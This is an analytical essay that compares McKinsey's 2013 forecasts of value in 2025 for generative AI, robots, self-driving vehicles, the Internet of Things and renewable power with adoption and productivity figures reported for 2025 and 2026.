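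But nearly all of that growth came from more people using AI, not from larger savings per user. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, 39.2 percent of workers used AI for their job in a typical week in the second quarter of 2026. Divided among those users, the total saving averages about 5.5 percent of their hours, almost the same as in November 2024. They used AI during 6.3 percent of all working hours, so an hour of use saved about 21 minutes. At that rate, even if every worker used AI all day, the saving would fall short of 38 percent. The survey's four-hour cap may hide larger gains among the heaviest users, where such gains would appear first.

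Economists who doubt that the gains will ever be so large can also point to forecasts of output. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) put the gain in American GDP at 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. In 2013, economists expected the world to produce $100 trillion in 2025. A 1.5 percent gain on that would be $1.5 trillion, less than a third of McKinsey's low estimate, and it would come ten years later than McKinsey forecast. But the projection rests on limited data about AI's first effects, and its authors warn that new evidence could change it significantly.

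Productivity figures do not yet show how much knowledge work AI had taken over by 2025. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annualised rate that would be remarkable if it lasted, but quarterly rates are volatile. Productivity rose by an ordinary 2.1 percent over the full year to that quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

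Hiring has changed more visibly. According to Humlum and Vestergaard, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of early-career Americans had fallen sharply since 2022 in occupations exposed to AI. If employers are giving beginners' work to AI, this could be the start of much larger savings. But the decline began when chatbots were new, so AI can hardly be the only cause. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern in Denmark, but the firms that had adopted AI did not account for it.

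On the evidence so far, McKinsey's main error about what software could do was to expect it perhaps a year or two too soon. It was much further off about how soon people would use the software, and its forecast of the value in 2025 was at least five times too large on any of these measures. Reaching the full value depends on employers handing whole tasks to AI agents, because the chatbot use recorded in surveys would not be enough.

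## How did the forecasts for robots, vehicles and other technologies turn out?

McKinsey estimated that robots would produce $1.7–4.5 trillion of value in 2025. They produced perhaps $0.4–0.5 trillion, even on assumptions that favour McKinsey. Driverless taxis and trucks on public roads produced well under $1 billion, compared with McKinsey's low estimate of $200 billion for vehicles. Its forecast for the Internet of Things was more accurate, and solar and wind power supplied a slightly larger share of electricity than it had expected.

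The estimate for robots has five parts, and the largest has nothing to do with replacing workers.

| Use of robots | Potential economic impact in 2025, $ trillion a year | McKinsey's main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Robotic limbs and exoskeletons | 0.6–2.0 | 2.5–5 million users, each gaining $240,000–390,000 |
| Industrial robots | 0.6–1.2 | 15–25 million more robots |
| Surgical robots | 0.2–0.6 | Robots assist in 5–15% of major operations in countries with developed health systems |
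| Household robots | 0.2–0.5 | 20–50 billion hours of housework saved, at $10 an hour |
| Commercial service robots | 0.1–0.2 | Robots take over some of service workers' tasks |
| All five | 1.7–4.5 | |

Health care, meaning robotic limbs, exoskeletons and surgery, accounts for $0.8–2.6 trillion of McKinsey's estimate for robots, about half of the total. Automating industrial and commercial service work accounts for $0.7–1.4 trillion. The top of that range is less than a third of the $4.5 trillion upper estimate for all uses of robots.

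### Robotic limbs and surgery

An exoskeleton is a powered frame that a person wears to stand and walk. McKinsey assumed that 5–10 percent of about 50 million amputees and people with impaired mobility in rich countries, or 2.5–5 million people, would have an exoskeleton or a robotic limb by 2025. It valued each user's longer or better life at $240,000–390,000, which gives a total of $0.6–1.95 trillion.

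But no user could gain $240,000 worth of health in a single year. McKinsey valued a year of life in full health at up to $100,000, and a person could gain that much in a year only by going from a state as bad as death to perfect health. Even if every device did that, 5 million users would gain $0.5 trillion a year, about a quarter of the high estimate.

The $240,000–390,000 must therefore cover several years of use, yet McKinsey appears to have counted all of it in 2025. If a device lasts eight years and helps equally each year, a user gains about $30,000–49,000 a year. The impact of limbs and exoskeletons would then fall to $0.08–0.24 trillion, and the total for robotics to about $1.2–2.7 trillion.

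McKinsey took the figure of 2.5–5 million people from the share of all disabled people who would have a device in 2025, which suggests that it counted existing users. The original sum would make sense if they were all getting their first device that year. McKinsey could then credit 2025 with the new devices' later benefits, as economists often do with the lives that an operation saves. At that rate, however, all 50 million people would have a device within 10 to 20 years.

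The number of users was tiny, which matters more than the correction. There doesn't seem to be a reliable worldwide count of exoskeletons, but makers' figures indicate the scale. Revenue at Ekso Bionics, an American maker, fell by $5.1 million, or 29 percent, in 2025 (Exoskeleton Report, 2026), which leaves about $12.5 million. Even at $25,000 each, far below the usual price of a medical exoskeleton, that would equal sales of only about 500 devices. An undated announcement from a competitor, Lifeward's *ReWalk Announces Placement of 500th Exoskeleton System*, reported 500 placements in the company's history to that point, across 26 countries.

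Insurance was one barrier, but coverage has started to improve. Medicare, the American public insurer for older and disabled people, announced coverage of personal exoskeletons in April 2024, as Mobility Management reported. Ekso's sales of personal devices in the Americas rose in 2025, but its sales of larger systems to health-care providers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell by more.

Artificial knees with a built-in computer are more common than exoskeletons, and people who got one after 2013 would count towards McKinsey's total. The total is probably still far short of 2.5 million, because these knees had been on sale for 16 years by 2013 without becoming standard. If there were 100,000 new users across all these devices, the value would be about $5 billion a year.

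Surgical robots have done much better. They assist a surgeon, who controls the instruments from a console. Intuitive (2026), which makes the da Vinci robot, reported about 3,153,000 operations with it in 2025, 18 percent more than in 2024. McKinsey started from 200 million major operations a year in countries with developed health systems, so its forecast of 5–15 percent meant 10–30 million. The da Vinci operations in 2025 equaled about 1.6 percent of that 200 million.

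Including other companies' robots would raise that share. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), an announcement from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, reprinted by LiveNews.co.nz, reports that makers sold 8,400 surgical robots in 2025. Intuitive placed only 1,721 da Vinci systems that year. If all the other robots assisted in as many operations as the da Vinci, the share would be about 3 percent, still below McKinsey's low assumption. Intuitive expects growth of 13–15 percent in 2026. At that pace, its robots would reach 10 million operations a year in about 2034.

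McKinsey's totals imply that each robot-assisted operation is worth about $20,000, which makes the operations of 2025 worth $0.06–0.13 trillion. This estimate is generous because McKinsey expected robots to save 60,000–180,000 lives a year, or about one for every 170 operations. Such a large reduction in deaths is hard to believe, since robotic surgery often replaces ordinary keyhole surgery, which already spares the patient a large incision.

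### Factories, homes and warehouses

Industrial robots are the easiest part of the forecast to check, because the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) has counted them for decades. Manufacturers sold 166,000 in 2011, and McKinsey assumed growth of 25–30 percent a year. Over the 14 years to 2025, that growth would have raised annual sales to 3.8–6.5 million and added about 18–28 million robots, roughly in line with the 15–25 million McKinsey's forecast required.

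The IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that factories installed just over 600,000 robots in 2025. Installations had grown by an average of a little under 10 percent a year since 2011. If they had grown by 25 percent a year, the 2025 total would have been more than six times as high. The IFR expects 806,000 installations in 2029, about a fifth of the lower figure that McKinsey's growth rate implied for 2025.

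The number of industrial robots in use reached 5 million in 2025. Even if factories had installed all of them since 2013, the increase would be only a fifth to a third of what McKinsey assumed. Its estimate implies a value of $40,000–48,000 a year for each additional robot, so 5 million would be worth at most $0.24 trillion a year.

Nearly all the recent growth has been in China, where installations rose by 20 percent in 2025 to 354,000 robots, or 59 percent of the world's total. Installations in the rest of the world stayed at about 246,000, as gains in the United States and India offset falls of 19 percent in Japan and 8 percent in Germany. Japan and Germany had high wages and long experience with robots, so the case for buying more should have been strong there.

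Manyika and colleagues used the robot Baxter to show why robot sales might rise sharply. It had two arms and a face on a screen, cost about $22,000, and could work next to people without a safety cage. A worker could teach it a task by moving its arms. If small factories could buy such a machine and set it up without an engineer, the market for robots would grow much larger.

Baxter's maker, Rethink Robotics, closed on 3 October 2018 because Baxter and its one-armed successor, Sawyer, sold poorly, according to Manufacturing AUTOMATION's *HAHN Group acquires all technology from Rethink Robotics* (2018). ProcessOnline's *Cobot pioneer Rethink Robotics closes down* (2018) quoted the chief executive, Scott Eckert, as writing that the company "didn't quite achieve the market success we had intended". The German group HAHN bought the patents and software and revived the company, which shut down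 again in 2025 (Demaitre, 2025, *Rethink Robotics shuts down — again*).

McKinsey was right that robots working alongside people would find buyers, but it chose the wrong machine, Baxter, as its example, and the market was much smaller than its forecast required. *Rise and Fall of Rethink Robotics*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, attributes Baxter's failure to designs that did not meet the needs of small and medium-sized manufacturers. Rethink had put safety and cost first, and its new technology made faults difficult to fix. Meanwhile, its Danish competitor Universal Robots, which had been selling a simpler arm since 2008, approached $250 million in annual revenue and hired more than 20 of Rethink's former employees.

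Companies now make similar promises about humanoid robots. They sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, according to an announcement reprinted by LiveNews.co.nz. The IFR says that most humanoids do specialised work and often need a person to control them remotely, and that the business case for using them in industry is weak.

Household robots came closer to McKinsey's estimate. Makers sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, 37 percent more than the year before. If each robot lasts four years and sales had been that high in all four, about 137 million would be in use. If each saved its owner an hour a week, which is reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner, the time would be worth about $0.07 trillion a year at McKinsey's $10 an hour. That is a third of the low estimate of $0.2 trillion. To reach that estimate, each robot would have to save nearly three hours a week, and few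 people spend that long vacuuming.

Commercial service robots carry goods, clean floors and guide visitors. Suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,500 for transport and logistics. The IFR collects these figures from a sample of 238 suppliers and warns that they don't cover the whole industry. Amazon, which builds many of its own robots, said in 2025 that it had a million in its warehouses. If 1.25 million robots were in use elsewhere and each did the work of a person paid $30,000 a year, their work would be worth about $0.04 trillion a year, or $0.07 trillion with Amazon's included.

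These five rough values add up to the $0.4–0.5 trillion given at the start. Correcting the counting of limbs and exoskeletons lowers McKinsey's low estimate to $1.2 trillion, which is still more than twice the outcome. Most of the remaining shortfall is in factories.

### Cars and trucks

McKinsey assumed that 10–20 percent of the world's 1.2 billion cars, or 120–240 million, could drive themselves in at least half of traffic situations by 2025. No company sold such a car in 2013. People buy roughly 80 million new cars a year, so reaching even the lower number would have required about one in five new cars to have this ability from 2018 onwards.

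Cars accounted for $0.1–1.4 trillion of the estimate and trucks for the remaining $0.1–0.5 trillion. Part of the value of cars came from freeing drivers' time, which McKinsey valued at $2–8 an hour. For illustration, a car that is on the road for an hour a day and drives itself half the time frees about 180 hours a year, worth $365–1,460. This comes to about $0.04 trillion a year for 120 million cars at the low hourly value and $0.35 trillion for 240 million at the high one.

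McKinsey also expected self-driving cars to have 70–90 percent fewer accidents and save 30,000–150,000 lives a year. If each person saved lived another 40 healthy years, McKinsey's top value of $100,000 a year would make each life worth $4 million, and 150,000 lives worth $0.6 trillion. Unlike the users of robotic limbs, the people saved would be different each year, so it is reasonable to count the full value of each life in the year it was saved.

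At the end of 2025 there were fewer than 10,000 driverless taxis in the world. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had roughly 2,500 in American cities, and the Chinese companies Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide had about 1,000 each. The worldwide total was less than 0.01% of the 120 million cars McKinsey assumed. Taxis cover much more distance than private cars, but even counting each one as ten cars leaves the share below 0.1%.

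Waymo said it provided 14 million rides in 2025. If each saved 20 minutes of a driver's work at $20 an hour, together they saved a little under $100 million. Doubling that to allow for the Chinese services gives about $200 million, a thousandth of McKinsey's low estimate for vehicles. The business has been growing quickly, and Waymo aimed to reach a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, which would save about $350 million a year by the same calculation.

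The cars seem to be as safe as McKinsey hoped. Waymo reports about 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. This is the company's own comparison, but it publishes the underlying data. The cars have saved few lives only because they have driven so little. Waymo's taxis covered about 100 million miles in 2025, and American drivers have a little over one fatal crash in that distance. Waymo therefore prevented about one death, compared with McKinsey's low estimate of 30,000.

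Private cars that let the driver look away from the road were also rare. Mercedes-Benz sold a system, Drive Pilot, that let drivers watch a film on some German motorways at up to 95 kilometres an hour. It did not work in towns or on ordinary roads, so it covered less than half of traffic situations. Demand was weak, and Mercedes left the system out of the revised S-Class it introduced in January 2026. China approved its first two such models in December 2025, for limited stretches of road.

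Driver-assistance systems are far more common, but the driver must watch the road constantly and be ready to take over. Tens of millions of cars can steer, brake and keep their distance on a motorway. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) also handles city streets, and the company reported about 1.1 million active users at the end of 2025.

Even if Tesla's system counts as "near-autonomous", a term McKinsey included in the name of this category, all 1.1 million cars would amount to less than 1 percent of the low assumption. They would also add little of the value that McKinsey attached to free time, since a driver who has to supervise the car can't read or work. Assistance systems can make driving less tiring, and automatic braking prevents some crashes, but McKinsey's estimate assumed cars that would avoid 70–90 percent of accidents.

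Driverless trucks had barely entered service by 2025. Aurora, an American company, began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston in May 2025 with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks it put an observer there at the request of the truck's manufacturer, although the software still drove. At the end of the year the company had only a handful of driverless trucks. It was aiming for several hundred by the end of 2026, but even those would carry a negligible share of the world's freight.

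McKinsey's forecast for vehicles was too high even as an estimate of potential. Political resistance, which the estimate left out, explains some of the delay. But Waymo was already carrying passengers in Arizona without a driver in 2020, and five years later it still had only about 2,500 cars. It had to map each city, test its cars there and buy expensive sensors. Even if a perfect system had been ready for sale in 2020, nearly a third of all new cars would have had to include it to reach 120 million cars by 2025. The estimate was supposed to account for how slowly cars are replaced.

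### The Internet of Things and renewable power

McKinsey's forecasts were more accurate for technologies that were already on sale in 2013 and that buyers could add gradually. According to Consultancy.uk's *Five predictions for 2025, revisited* (2025), McKinsey first put the annual economic impact of the Internet of Things in 2025 at $2.7–6.2 trillion, raised that to $3.9–11.1 trillion in 2015, and cut it in a 2021 review to $2.8–6.3 trillion, almost exactly the 2013 range. The review estimated that users had captured $1.6 trillion of value in 2020. At 11 percent annual growth, that value would have reached the low end of the 2013 range by 2025, but McKinsey has not published a figure for that year. Its forecast for renewable power was slightly too low. McKinsey thought solar and wind could supply 16 percent of the world's electricity by 2025 if governments adopted strong climate policies.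 They supplied about 15 percent in 2024 and between 17 and 18 percent in the first nine months of 2025, according to the energy think tank Ember. Many governments did less than that scenario required, but solar panels had become so cheap that people bought them anyway.
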